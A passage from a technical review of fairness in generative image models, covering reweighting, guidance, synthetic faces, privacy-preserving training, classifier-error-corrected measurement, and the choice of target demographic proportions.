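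Resampling avoids most of this noise but repeats the rare images. If 200,000 draws are split equally between the groups, the generator is trained on each B photograph about 1,000 times and each A photograph about 111 times. A large network can then start to reproduce the photographs instead of learning what they have in common. Berns and colleagues cite research on language models in which passages duplicated in the training text came out far more often than passages that appeared once. Having few examples can also harm the images without any repetition. In *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025), Chen, Villa and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a version of CIFAR-100 with only five pictures of worms. Most of the worms it generated clustered around those five.

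The effective sample size is also useful for checking estimated weights, because it needs no group labels. In the FFHQ experiment by Kim, Na and colleagues, correct weights would have given the skewed set of 40,000 images an effective size of 25,600. The classifier gave more than three quarters of the images a weight below 0.01, so the effective size of the set was about 10,000 at most, assuming the other weights were of ordinary size. A developer who saw that number before training would have good reason to distrust the weights.

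### Why FID can punish balance

FID depends on the mix of groups as well as on the pictures themselves. The size of this effect is easiest to see with a one-dimensional embedding, where FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose A images centre on 0 and B images on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares four generators, two that draw flawless, varied pictures and two that have collapsed to a single picture for each group.

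| Generator | FID against the 90/10 originals | FID against a balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Varied pictures, 90/10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Varied pictures, 50/50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| One picture per group, 90/10 | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| One picture per group, 50/50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The flawless balanced generator gets the worst score of the four when they are compared with the skewed original images, slightly worse than even the balanced generator that can produce only two pictures. The ranking makes sense when the generators are compared with a balanced set instead.

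Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by computing their FID scores against a version of CelebA with equal shares of each group, which they could build because CelebA has labels. Berns and colleagues propose a weighted FID that needs no labels. It leaves the statistics of the generated images alone and replaces those of the training images with weighted ones:

$$\mu^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad C^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i (x_i - \mu^*)(x_i - \mu^*)^\top}{\sum_i w_i},$$

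where $x_i$ is the embedding of training image $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. With weights of 5/9 and 5, the 900/100 collection gets the same mean and covariance as a balanced one, so the weighted FID reproduces the last column of the table.

Weighted FID removes the mismatch between what the generator was trained to produce and what the score compares it with, but it cannot show that the weights were wrong. If the weights favour images with hats too much, a generator that draws too many hats will still get a good weighted FID. The weighted statistics also rest on fewer effective images, and FID is higher when the sets are small. In a test by d'Audiffret and colleagues, the same steered model scored 6.59 with 5,000 images and 2.48 with 50,000.

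Diversity weights worsened the digit generators' ordinary FID but not their weighted FID, so much of the apparent loss in quality came from changing the target distribution. Precision and recall also fell, but Berns and colleagues measured both against the unweighted digits, so it is unclear how much fidelity the generators lost.

### What weighting did to faces

Choi and colleagues describe the quality loss from their importance weights as slight, both for gender alone and for gender combined with hair colour. They also warn of a subtler loss. The groups become more even, but other features vary less, because the additional B images all derive from a small number of B photographs. In the 900/100 example, an unweighted generator that draws 1,000 pictures makes about one for each training photograph in either group. After weighting, it makes five for each B photograph and roughly one for every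 two A photographs.

They add that FID may miss this trade-off even with a balanced comparison set, since it can still give a better score to a model trained on more data with little correction. Another of their experiments shows a drawback that FID doesn't measure. They generated 135,000 faces, added them to a skewed set of 165,000 real ones, and trained a classifier to predict whether annotators had labelled a face as attractive. With faces from an unweighted generator, the classifier was 79% accurate and its measure of unequal treatment of men and women was 0.032, where 0 is equal. With faces from the weighted generator, the measure fell to 0.002 and accuracy to 75%. Some of that lost accuracy was probably unavoidable, because women in CelebA have this label far more often than men, so a classifier gains accuracy by relying on gender.

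The number of rare images available for training largely determines whether weighting helps or hurts. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Kim, Na and colleagues, fixed weights improved FID with 5,000 reference images but worsened it with 500.

### Faces that all look straight ahead

Steering a trained generator reduces variety in another way. On CelebA-HQ, d'Audiffret and colleagues generated six faces from the same starting noise with and without their fairness guidance. Without guidance, all six were women, one looking away from the camera and another turning her head. Guidance changed three of them into men and made the faces sharper, but it also made every face frontal and centred. This is probably because guidance pushes each image to match a phrase such as "a photo of a man" as closely as possible, and the clearest examples of a man's face are frontal portraits.

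In their experiments on CelebA, image quality falls further as the guidance gets stronger. The table gives the FID against a set in which half the people wear eyeglasses, and the share of generated people who wear them.

| Guidance strength | People with eyeglasses | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 16.2 |
| 100 | 19% | 12.1 |
| 200 | 27% | 11.6 |
| 400 | 36% | 15.5 |
| 600 | 39% | 21.2 |

At first, balance and measured quality improve together, because the output moves towards the balanced comparison set. Beyond a strength of about 200, damage to the pictures outweighs the gain from a better mix, and the output is still far from an even split. Gender started much closer to even, at about 57/43, and a strength of 5 brought it to 52/48 without worsening FID (6.25, compared with 6.31 unsteered). Removing the last two percentage points of skew with a strength of 50 raised FID to 8.08.

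To restore variety, d'Audiffret and colleagues add a second push. At chosen sampling steps, the method takes the model's estimate of the clean image, adds fresh noise, and denoises it again. It then compares the embedding $m$ that their adapter predicts before and after:

$$f_{\text{div}}(x) = 1 - \langle m(x_\sigma),\, m(\hat{x}_s) \rangle,$$

where $x_\sigma$ is the noisy image during sampling and $\hat{x}_s$ the re-noised estimate. Denoising changes an unusual face more than a typical one, the same effect that the minority score of Um, Lee and Ye relies on. Guidance towards a higher $f_{\text{div}}$ moves the images away from the typical ones. In the six examples, one woman then looked older, and one man turned his head and gained a moustache.

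The measured benefit is modest. For gender on CelebA, the second push raised the Vendi Score from 6.26 to 6.43, improved FID from 6.59 to 6.44 and reduced the fairness discrepancy from 0.031 to 0.006. For eyeglasses, the Vendi Score rose from 6.62 to 6.91, but FID worsened from 11.5 to 12.4. Generating 50,000 images took 3% longer for gender and 12% longer for eyeglasses.

Pushing a generator too hard towards unusual images damages picture quality. D'Audiffret and colleagues also tested an older diversity method without fairness guidance, and scored it by how close its output came to the rarest real faces. At the setting with the best score, precision had dropped from 0.97 to 0.77 and the faces had visible artefacts. As with FID, a good score did not guarantee good pictures.

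### How many rare images are enough

Balance and quality conflict most when the rare group has few images, and its share of the data matters less. In a web collection of 100 million images where group B makes up 1%, equal shares would cut the effective sample size by 96%, a much steeper fall than in the 900/100 example. But the effective sample size would still be about 4 million, and the one million B images are over six times as many as the whole CelebA training set. With that much data, the main drawback of balancing is longer training. Narrow combinations of attributes are still difficult, because a group that makes up 0.001% of the same collection has only 1,000 images.

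Balance and image quality conflict when the target lies far from what the model has learned, as with eyeglasses, or when quality can only be measured against a skewed comparison set. When the rare group has plenty of images and quality is measured against the target mix, much of the rebalancing also improves quality. A skewed generator often draws the rare group worst, so extra attention to that group raises the average quality of a balanced set of pictures.

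Weighting could still lower image quality for the common group, since a network of fixed size has to divide its capacity between the common and rare groups. The long-tailed diffusion experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that this does not have to happen.

### Borrowing from the common classes

A long-tailed dataset has a few classes with many images and many classes with few. Chen and colleagues used a version of the ImageNet photo collection in which the rarest classes have about 1% as many images as the most common. The red wine class, for example, has 13 images. Their method addresses the case where a developer already knows which images are rare but has too few of them. It doesn't solve the problem of missing labels, since every image in their dataset has a class label.

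A diffusion model of this kind can predict the noise in an image either with the class label or with the label left blank, and ordinary guidance already uses both predictions. Chen and colleagues add a loss that keeps the two close together:

$$\frac{t}{T}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise, $c$ the class, $\varnothing$ the blank label and $t$ the noise level out of a maximum of $T$. The factor $t/T$ makes the loss strongest when the image is almost pure noise. At that stage the model settles the layout and rough shapes, and pictures of different classes that start from the same noise still look much alike. The blank-label prediction draws on all the images, so a rare class can take its layouts from the common ones.

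The other added loss discourages near-identical outputs by pushing apart the network's internal representations of the different images in a batch. It uses the blank label because, with the class label, the network could satisfy much of the loss by separating the classes while the images within each class stayed alike. The first loss then carries the added variety over to the labelled predictions.

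The next table compares three ways of training the same model for 900,000 steps. Precision and recall are percentages.

| Training | FID | FID, rare classes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | 33.9 | 70.3 | 18.6 |
| Resampling | 16.7 | – | 73.6 | 16.6 |
| Resampling and both losses | 15.1 | 22.5 | 75.7 | 17.3 |

Resampling alone gave better pictures but less variety (lower recall), as expected when rare images are repeated. The two losses recovered about a third of the lost recall and improved FID further. They make each training step take about 1.3 times as long, but the model was already ahead after 700,000 steps, with an FID of 16.3.

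TinyImageNet, a smaller collection, allows a comparison with balanced data. In its long-tailed version, the rarest third of the classes has about 3% of the images. Resampling and the two losses lowered the FID for those classes from 40.1 to 30.4. A model trained on the full balanced collection reached 25.6, so the method closed two thirds of the gap. The FID for the most common third of the classes stayed at 21.3, so their image quality did not drop, at least by this measure.

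With the new losses, the generated worms filled the space between the five training pictures instead of clustering around them, but they did not go far beyond it. Common classes can supply poses, backgrounds and compositions, but features that only the rare class has must come from its own images. This is encouraging for faces, since groups of people have much in common, but Chen and colleagues did not test their method on a face dataset. A developer without labels would also need a substitute for the class label, such as a cluster number or a caption.

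### Synthetic people in place of heavier weights

A developer can also fill the gap with generated images. In the 900/100 example, adding 800 synthetic B images would even out the groups and let every image keep a weight of 1. The nominal effective sample size would be 1,800, but the actual gain depends on what the generator learned from other data. If it learned about B only from the same 100 photographs, its images would add no information.

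In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) built a balanced dataset of 150,000 synthetic images of people. A face-recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers that describes whose face it is. They collected about 50,000 of these lists from three existing datasets, used a classifier to label them by age, race and gender, and trained a small model, ID-Flow, to generate new lists for any combination of labels. An existing diffusion model, Arc2Face, then turned 28,000 new lists into faces. About 15,000 faces remained after filtering, and other image models placed each in roughly ten scenes with captions.

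Karpukhin and colleagues measured balance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, averaged over age, race and gender. It was 0.048 for SynthFaces and 0.449 for FFHQ. They also tried the simpler method of prompting a text-to-image model, Flux.2, for each kind of person in turn. This lowered the divergence from 0.891 with a generic prompt to 0.101, but it made the faces more alike, much as guidance did. The average distance from each face to its nearest neighbour fell from 0.257 to 0.201, compared with 0.751 for ID-Flow.

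Filtering also improved image quality but reduced balance. Karpukhin and colleagues removed faces with unnatural colours, visible defects or mismatched labels, as well as identities that were too similar to one another. This improved FID from 65.6 to 57.7, but the divergence for age rose from almost 0 to 0.12. The overly similar identities were concentrated in combinations of age and race that were rare in the data used to train ID-Flow. A generator trained on unbalanced data can therefore reproduce the scarcity that its synthetic images were meant to correct. Jain and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a new GAN on the balanced output of an old one, as the new GAN covered less of the variety within each class.

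Synthetic people may have an advantage in privacy. Karpukhin and colleagues measured how far each new identity lies from the nearest real one in the training data, on a scale where 0 means the same direction in the embedding and 1 means unrelated. The average was 0.74 for ID-Flow and 0.43 for a simple blend of real identities. Even with a high average, a few synthetic faces could closely resemble real people, and those are the cases that matter to the people they resemble.

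### Rare people and their privacy

Heavier weights increase the risk that a generator memorises someone, and they do so for exactly the people who are rare in the data. Kim, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *PFGuard*, examine what happens when a developer also wants a formal guarantee against memorisation. The usual standard is differential privacy. A training procedure $M$ meets it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one image and any set $O$ of possible results,

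$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the finished generator would have been almost equally likely without any given person's photograph.

The standard way to achieve this is to limit how far each image can move the network. Training clips every gradient longer than a threshold $C$ down to length $C$, then adds random noise in proportion to $C$. Importance weights interfere with this whether training applies them before or after clipping. If training multiplies a B image's gradient by 5 after clipping, that image can move the network by up to $5C$, but the noise is only enough to hide a movement of $C$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

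Applying the weights before clipping keeps the guarantee but loses the balance. Suppose every gradient in the 900/100 example has length 1 and $C$ is 1. The weights shorten each A gradient to 5/9 and lengthen each B gradient to 5, and clipping then cuts the B gradients back to 1. The A images contribute 500 in total and the B images 100, so B has a sixth of the influence instead of half. Raising $C$ to 5 restores the balance but makes the noise five times as strong, which lowers image quality.

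PFGuard handles balance and privacy separately. It divides the training data into parts that don't overlap and trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each part with balanced batches. In a GAN, the teachers are discriminators. The generator has no access to the photographs and learns only from the teachers' combined outputs, to which PFGuard adds noise. Since each photograph belongs to one part, it can influence only one teacher, however often that teacher trains on it. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even though balancing uses photographs of under-represented groups more often.

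PFGuard's design needs group labels to give every part of the data the same mix of groups, and it worsens the shortage of rare images for each teacher. With ten teachers in the 900/100 example, each would have 90 images of A and ten of B, so its balanced batches would keep repeating the same ten B images. Adding teachers reduces any one person's influence on the combined answer but leaves each teacher with even fewer images of B.

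## How fairness of generated images is measured

Developers can rebalance a dataset without group labels, but checking whether this worked requires counting the groups in the generated images. An attribute classifier trained on labelled faces usually does the counting. Most of the group shares and fairness discrepancies in published experiments come from these counts, so these figures include the classifiers' errors.

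### What a classifier's mistakes do to the count

Suppose a generator draws groups A and B equally often, and the classifier is right for 97% of A images and 90% of B images. Out of 1,000 generated images, the classifier labels 485 of the 500 A images correctly and mislabels 50 of the 500 B images as A. This gives 535 images labelled A and 465 labelled B, a split of 53.5/46.5. The fairness discrepancy (the distance between the measured shares and the target) is then $\sqrt{0.035^2 + 0.035^2}$, or about 0.05, although the true value is 0.

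The same mistakes can hide a real skew. If A's true share is $p$, the reported share is

$$r = 0.97\,p + 0.10\,(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.87\,p.$$

At $p = 0.46$ this gives 0.50, so a generator that produces 46% A and 54% B gets a perfect score, a better score than a generator that produces equal numbers of each. The relative error is larger for rare groups. If B makes up 2% of the output, the classifier labels about 4.7% of the images as B, more than twice the true share.

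Generating more images doesn't remove the classifier's error, because it only reduces the random variation in the count. Sorting 200 images by hand gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is as large as the classifier's error in the 50/50 example. A hand count of that size can therefore be as accurate as an uncorrected automatic count of a million images.

The error is predictable, however, so a developer can undo it. Let $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ be the rates at which the classifier is right for each group. Solving the equation above for $p$ gives

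$$p = \frac{r - (1-\alpha_B)}{\alpha_A + \alpha_B - 1}.$$

In the example, (0.535 − 0.10)/0.87 = 0.5. The denominator is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. Dividing by it magnifies the sampling noise, by a factor of 1.15 here and by a factor of 2 for a classifier that is right 75% of the time for both groups.

With more than two groups, the correction needs the full table of error rates. If $\alpha_{i|j}$ is the probability that the classifier assigns label $i$ to an image of group $j$, and $r_i$ is the share of images it labels $i$, the true shares $p_j$ solve $\sum_j \alpha_{i|j}\,p_j = r_i$. Gerych and colleagues instead corrected for errors using the probability that an image labelled B really shows B. That probability changes with the generator's mix of groups, whereas $\alpha_{i|j}$ doesn't, so a developer can measure the $\alpha_{i|j}$ values once and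 reuse them on any generator with similar images.

### Testing the correction on hand-labelled images

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, call this correction CLEAM, for classifier error-aware measurement. To test it, they paid online workers to label generated images so that the true share of each group was known. The set has about 9,000 images from each of two GANs trained on celebrity faces, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Four workers judged each image, and the majority decided its label. All four agreed on 97% of the GAN images and 99% of the Stable Diffusion images.

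Women made up 64.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2. The table shows what four classifiers reported, and the share after correction.

| Classifier | Right for women | Right for men | Reported share of women | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

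The last classifier, which is right 86% of the time on average, made a 64/36 generator look close to even, with a discrepancy of about 0.05 instead of 0.20.

Teo and colleagues report errors relative to the true share, so the best classifier's 4.98% error means its estimate was off by 3.2 percentage points. Correction reduced the relative error to 0.62%. Averaged over the four classifiers, the error for gender and for black hair on the two GANs fell from 8.2–9.7% to 0.4–1.2%. For Stable Diffusion, with CLIP as the classifier, it fell from 5.75% to 0.44%.

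They also estimate a 95% confidence interval from 30 batches of 400 images. For ResNet-18, the uncorrected interval (60.2% to 61.8%) did not contain the true share, but the corrected interval (62.9% to 64.6%) did.

CLEAM measures the classifier's error rates on real labelled photographs, because generated images usually have no labels. The correction would be unreliable if the error rates were different on generated faces, but for these models the rates agreed to within about two percentage points. A mismatch of that size has a small effect. If the classifier in the 50/50 example were right for only 88% of the generated B images, and the developer still assumed 90%, the corrected share of A would be about 51% instead of 50%. Blurry or distorted images could widen the mismatch, so a developer whose rebalancing has reduced image quality should label a few hundred generated images and measure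 the error rates again.

Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a classifier's predicted probabilities more reliable, left the error for the "attractive" label in CelebA at 12.4% because it doesn't change which label the classifier predicts. CLEAM reduced the error to 2.0%.

### Which published results survive

Some reported advances in fair generation are smaller than these measurement errors. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung count their own transfer-learning method among them. Its discrepancy was 0.105, against 0.107 for importance weighting, which means the larger group made up about 57.4% of the generated images instead of 57.6%.

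Larger differences between generators are more reliable than the size of the classifier's errors suggests. When the same classifier labels both generators' images, a group's measured share rises steadily with its true share, so the classifier normally ranks the generators correctly. Near an even split, though, a slightly skewed generator can score as fairer than a balanced one. Um and Suh's comparison at the smallest reference set, roughly 60/40 for their method against 74/26 for importance weights, is far outside the range where this can happen.

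Teo and colleagues checked importance weighting directly by training two BigGANs on CelebA, one with Choi and colleagues' weights and one without.

| Attribute and generator | Reported majority share | Corrected majority share |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, unweighted | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| Gender, weighted | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Black hair, unweighted | 72.9% | 80.3% |
| Black hair, weighted | 71.6% | 78.5% |

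The confidence intervals of the weighted and unweighted generators don't overlap, so the weights reduced the skew. Correction barely changes the improvement for gender, but it moves both black-hair figures by about seven points. Weighting still left far more skew than Choi and colleagues found. Their classifier counted 52 women and 48 men in a sample of 100 faces. The results may differ because the two experiments used reference sets of different sizes.

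The measured gender balance also depends on the wording of the test prompt, and classifier correction doesn't fix a badly chosen one. In the hand-labelled Stable Diffusion images, women made up 18.6% of the faces for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person", although these prompts mean nearly the same thing. An evaluation that uses only one of them could find a strong skew towards men or almost none, so a result that doesn't hold across several wordings is weak evidence about the model.

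Newer classifiers agree well with one another on clear images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace on 1,832 faces from two recent models. The correct label came from the prompt, which named a race and gender for everyone in the picture, such as "a group of three Black women". Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two classifiers always agree, ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across the pairs. But a model that follows such a prompt probably draws clear examples of the named group. A neutral prompt leaves more faces near the boundary between groups, where classifiers differ.

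### Equal numbers, unequal pictures

Even a perfect count of the generated images in each group does not measure their quality. Kenfack and colleagues' GAN generated dark-skinned faces rarely and poorly. Filtering out surplus light-skinned faces would correct the proportions but would not improve the images of dark-skinned faces.

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, show that this gap can be arbitrarily large. They measure quality with an f-divergence, a family of distances between two distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $P$ be the target distribution, $Q$ the generator's distribution, $P_a$ and $Q_a$ their parts within group $a$, and $\pi_a$ the group's share. If the generator has the right shares, the total divergence is simply the weighted average of the divergences within the groups:

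$$D_f(P \Vert Q) = \sum_a \pi_a\, D_f(P_a \Vert Q_a).$$

An average over groups can hide poor results for one of them. In an illustration with two equally common groups, three generators all produce the correct shares and have a total divergence of 1. One has the same divergence for both groups, while each of the others has 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other. The general theorem applies to any target with equal shares. For any total divergence above zero and below the maximum, some generator has perfect shares but a divergence for one group that is higher than for any other group by almost that total.

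They propose a criterion called equalized generative treatment, which requires the divergences of any two groups to differ by at most a tolerance $\delta$:

$$\big|\,D_f(P_a \Vert Q_a) - D_f(P_{a'} \Vert Q_{a'})\,\big| \le \delta.$$

Meeting it has a price. If every group lies within $\delta$ of the worst-served one, so does the average. The worst-served group, in turn, can't do better than the best model available for the hardest group. With $Q_a^*$ as the best available model of group $a$, this gives

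$$D_f(P \Vert Q) \ge \max_a D_f(P_a \Vert Q_a^*) - \delta.$$

Suppose the best achievable divergence is 0.1 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and A makes up 90% of the target. A generator that does its best for both groups has a total divergence of 0.14. Setting $\delta = 0$ requires equal divergence for both groups, so the total must be at least 0.5, and the pictures of A have to get much worse while those of B get no better. Because a criterion of equal quality can reward a developer for making the better pictures worse, there is good reason to publish each group's quality as well as the gap between them.

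The training method that Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec derive from their theory doesn't require this. It minimises the divergence for the group where it is currently highest. For diffusion models, it picks the group with the higher loss at each noise level, and smooths the losses over time so that one unusual batch doesn't determine the choice.

They tested it on two versions of a diffusion model trained on FFHQ faces, with men and women as the groups. The versions differ in how they scale the noise. Before any fairness training, they discarded some generated images so that the shares of men and women matched the target, which was either equal shares or the shares in the data. Precision still differed between the groups by up to 3.2 percentage points, and recall by up to 7.7. The next table compares ways of fine-tuning, with the gaps in precision and recall in percentage points.

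| Training | Precision gap, version 1 | Recall gap, version 1 | FID gap, version 1 | Precision gap, version 2 | Recall gap, version 2 | FID gap, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.2 | 0.34 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 0.35 |
| Gender as an input | 1.6 | 6.8 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| Group weights | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.04 |
| Worst group first | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

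Training on the worst-served group first nearly closed the gaps in precision and recall. The methods rank differently by FID, with group weights doing far better on the second version. Whether two groups are treated equally therefore depends on the quality measure as well as the generator. The gaps also narrowed partly because results for the better-served group got worse. In the first version, its recall fell from 91.7% to 86.6%.

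Across all their experiments, including some on text, Vérine and colleagues found almost no correlation between errors in the groups' shares and gaps in quality. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because their two measures of share error were perfectly negatively correlated. Presumably this was because each run enforced either equal shares or the shares in the data, so the shares hardly varied otherwise.

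Comparing quality by group takes more labelling than counting the generated images in each group, because the evaluator also has to sort the real comparison images by group. Fine-tuning for the worst-served group also needs labels during training. A developer who rebalanced without labels can still measure the quality gap on a small labelled test set, but an estimate of recall from 100 real images of a group will be rough.

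### Diversity scores cannot count groups

The Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of distinct images in a set, would avoid these problems because it needs no labels. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) compared the output of well-known pretrained generators with real images from ImageNet, FFHQ and the captioned photo collection MS-COCO. The generated sets scored lower than the real ones at every sample size tested, up to 20,000 images.

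The generated and real samples need to be the same size because the score rises with sample size. Twenty images can score at most 20, even if they come from a population of 1,000 equally common kinds. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as independent samples are added, and on their datasets the score was still rising at 20,000 samples. Comparing 5,000 generated images with 20,000 real ones would therefore exaggerate the generator's shortfall in diversity.

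The size of the training set explains part of the gap in diversity. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, produced less diverse images when trained on 500,000 ImageNet images instead of 1,000,000, and less diverse images again when trained on 100,000. A diffusion model trained on shrinking portions of FFHQ followed the same pattern. Giving unusual images more weight after generation raised the Vendi Score of a diffusion model trained on FFHQ from 210 to 248, and brought the weighted set slightly closer to the test images.

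These measurements don't show which groups are missing. If groups A and B have nothing in common and each contains 30 effectively different images, Friedman and Dieng's formula gives a balanced generator a score of 60 and a generator with a 90/10 split about 42. But a 90/10 generator with 45 effectively different images per group scores about 62, more than the balanced one, perhaps because its backgrounds vary more. Today's generators could likewise score lower because they have lost poses, scenery or people, and Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov did not count groups.

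Text-to-image models add another complication, because varied prompts produce varied pictures even from a rigid model. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, separate the two sources. Let $T$ be the prompts and $X$ the images, with $K_T$ and $K_X$ their similarity matrices, and let $H$ be the entropy behind the Vendi Score. Their score is

$$\exp\!\Big(H\big(\tfrac{1}{n}K_X \odot K_T\big) - H\big(\tfrac{1}{n}K_T\big)\Big),$$

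where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, so that two images count as similar only if their prompts are similar too. The ordinary score equals this one multiplied by a factor for the variety that comes from the prompts.

Suppose half the prompts ask for a doctor and half for a nurse, and a generator makes every doctor a man and every nurse a woman, with nothing else varying. Its ordinary Vendi Score is 2, the same as for a generator that splits each occupation evenly between men and women. The conditional score is 1 for the stereotyped generator and 2 for the even one. An overall count of men and women would not reveal the stereotype either, because the total is split 50/50, so evaluators should also count groups separately for each prompt.

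Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung tested a method that estimates each group's share of the generated images by measuring how similar the images are to a small labelled control set. Its average error for gender was about 14% on both GANs, far higher than CLEAM's.

### Which proportions to aim for

Every score of this kind compares the output with a target, so the same images can be rated fair against one target and unfair against another. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) finds two common targets in the literature, equal shares for all groups and the groups' shares in some real population. A third approach lets the target depend on the prompt or the user.

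The best argument for equal shares is that a prompt such as "a doctor" calls for a picture of one person, who could be anybody, and workforce figures partly record past exclusion that there is no reason for a generator to repeat. Equal shares also need no population data, which don't exist for many prompts, such as "a smiling person". Their weakness is that they depend on the list of categories. White people get a third of the pictures if the categories are white, Black and everyone else, but a seventh if they are the seven racial categories of FairFace.

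The argument for population shares is accuracy. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which pictures changed what people believed about the real make-up of groups. The same studies can also support equal shares, since pictures of female engineers may broaden viewers' ideas of who becomes an engineer. But if viewers treat pictures as evidence, equal shares would also mislead them about how unequal a profession still is. Existing models also fail to match population shares. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues describe an earlier test in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce shares.

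Some prompts have a factual answer. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, use the example of the six women who programmed the ENIAC, an early computer. Using a metric on which lower values are better, they compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an equal split and with the top 100 Google Images results, which mostly showed women.

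| Generator | Gap to equal shares | Gap to the search results |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| With a method that balances gender | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Balancing nearly removed the gap between the generated images and equal group shares, but left a large gap between the images and the historical record. In 2024, Google's Gemini made the mistake of drawing racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. Search results are a convenient reference, but they come from another system with its own skew, so they would be a poor standard for most prompts.

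In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) let the user ask for equal shares, name a country or set any other mix. A language model looks up figures, with sources and a confidence score, and rewrites the prompt for each group in proportion to those figures. In their example for "doctor", the figures were 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A set of 100 pictures would include about six Black doctors under this target and 25 under equal shares of the same four categories. If the language model finds no reliable figures, the system uses equal shares of six skin types.

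Nizam and Davis offer a record that others can inspect and dispute. They don't claim that a chosen target is right, and they accept that a user may choose a biased one. The record is incomplete when the target is based on an occupation. Population figures come in racial categories, but Nizam and Davis measure skin tone in the generated images because they don't think anyone can read race reliably from a face. They can therefore report only whether skin tones moved in the expected direction, not whether the images met the target. When the target is stated in skin types, they can measure how far the images miss it as the sum of squared differences between the wanted and actual shares, which is the square of the fairness discrepancy.

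Equal shares for each group seem the better default target for open prompts about ordinary people. When a prompt names a real event or group, the target should match the facts. Publishing the raw shares lets readers apply a different target.

A target also needs a tolerance, since a finite sample will rarely match it exactly. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues found that most studies measure the distance to an ideal without saying what distance is acceptable. The choice of tolerance has to take sample size into account. With a tolerance of five points, a perfectly even generator would fail by chance about a third of the time when tested on 100 images, but only about once in 600 tests on 1,000 images.

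### Combinations of attributes

A generator can be balanced on each attribute separately and still leave out a whole group. Suppose half its faces are women's and half have dark skin, but every dark-skinned face is a man's. Separate counts by gender and skin tone would both give 50/50, even though the generator produces no dark-skinned women.

Jung, Oesterling and colleagues measure the worst such gap. Their score takes a set $\mathcal{C}$ of functions that each single out some part of the population, such as women, or older Black women, and finds the one on which generated and reference images differ most:

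$$\sup_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c(x)]\,\big|.$$

The generator in the example has a gap of 0 when each function uses only one attribute, but functions that use pairs of attributes reveal the missing women.

They tested several correction methods on prompts for occupations. FairDiffusion, which corrected only gender in this comparison, reduced the gap from 1.18 to 0.27 when the functions measured only gender. When the functions also measured age and race, the gap was 1.32, against 1.89 for the uncorrected model. Fine-tuning the model on the combined score reduced the gap to 0.08 for gender alone and 0.25 for all three attributes. Since FairDiffusion was not applied to age or race, its result is mainly a criticism of tests that measure only gender.

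As more attributes are combined, each combination soon has too few images for a reliable estimate. Two genders, seven racial categories and seven age bands make 98 combinations, so 1,000 images provide about ten of each. The standard error of a 1% share is then about 0.3 points, nearly a third of the share itself. Jung and colleagues describe a case with 27 attributes and more than 7 billion combinations, for which a full count would need about as many images as there are people on Earth. They restrict $\mathcal{C}$, for instance to combinations of two or three attributes, which makes the estimate reliable but leaves gaps in finer combinations undetected. Adding functions to $\mathcal{C}$ can raise the maximum but not lower it, so scores from different sets of functions aren't comparable.

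### What the labels leave out

Most of these tests sort people into two genders and a handful of racial groups. *HoloFair* (2026), a fairness benchmark and correction method, describes such categories as inherently reductive and warns that people could misuse demographic classifiers. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung studied only attributes with two values because larger labelled datasets weren't available. They note that hair may be grey rather than simply black or not black. Correcting for classifier error can't solve this problem, because the correction assumes that every image has a true label.

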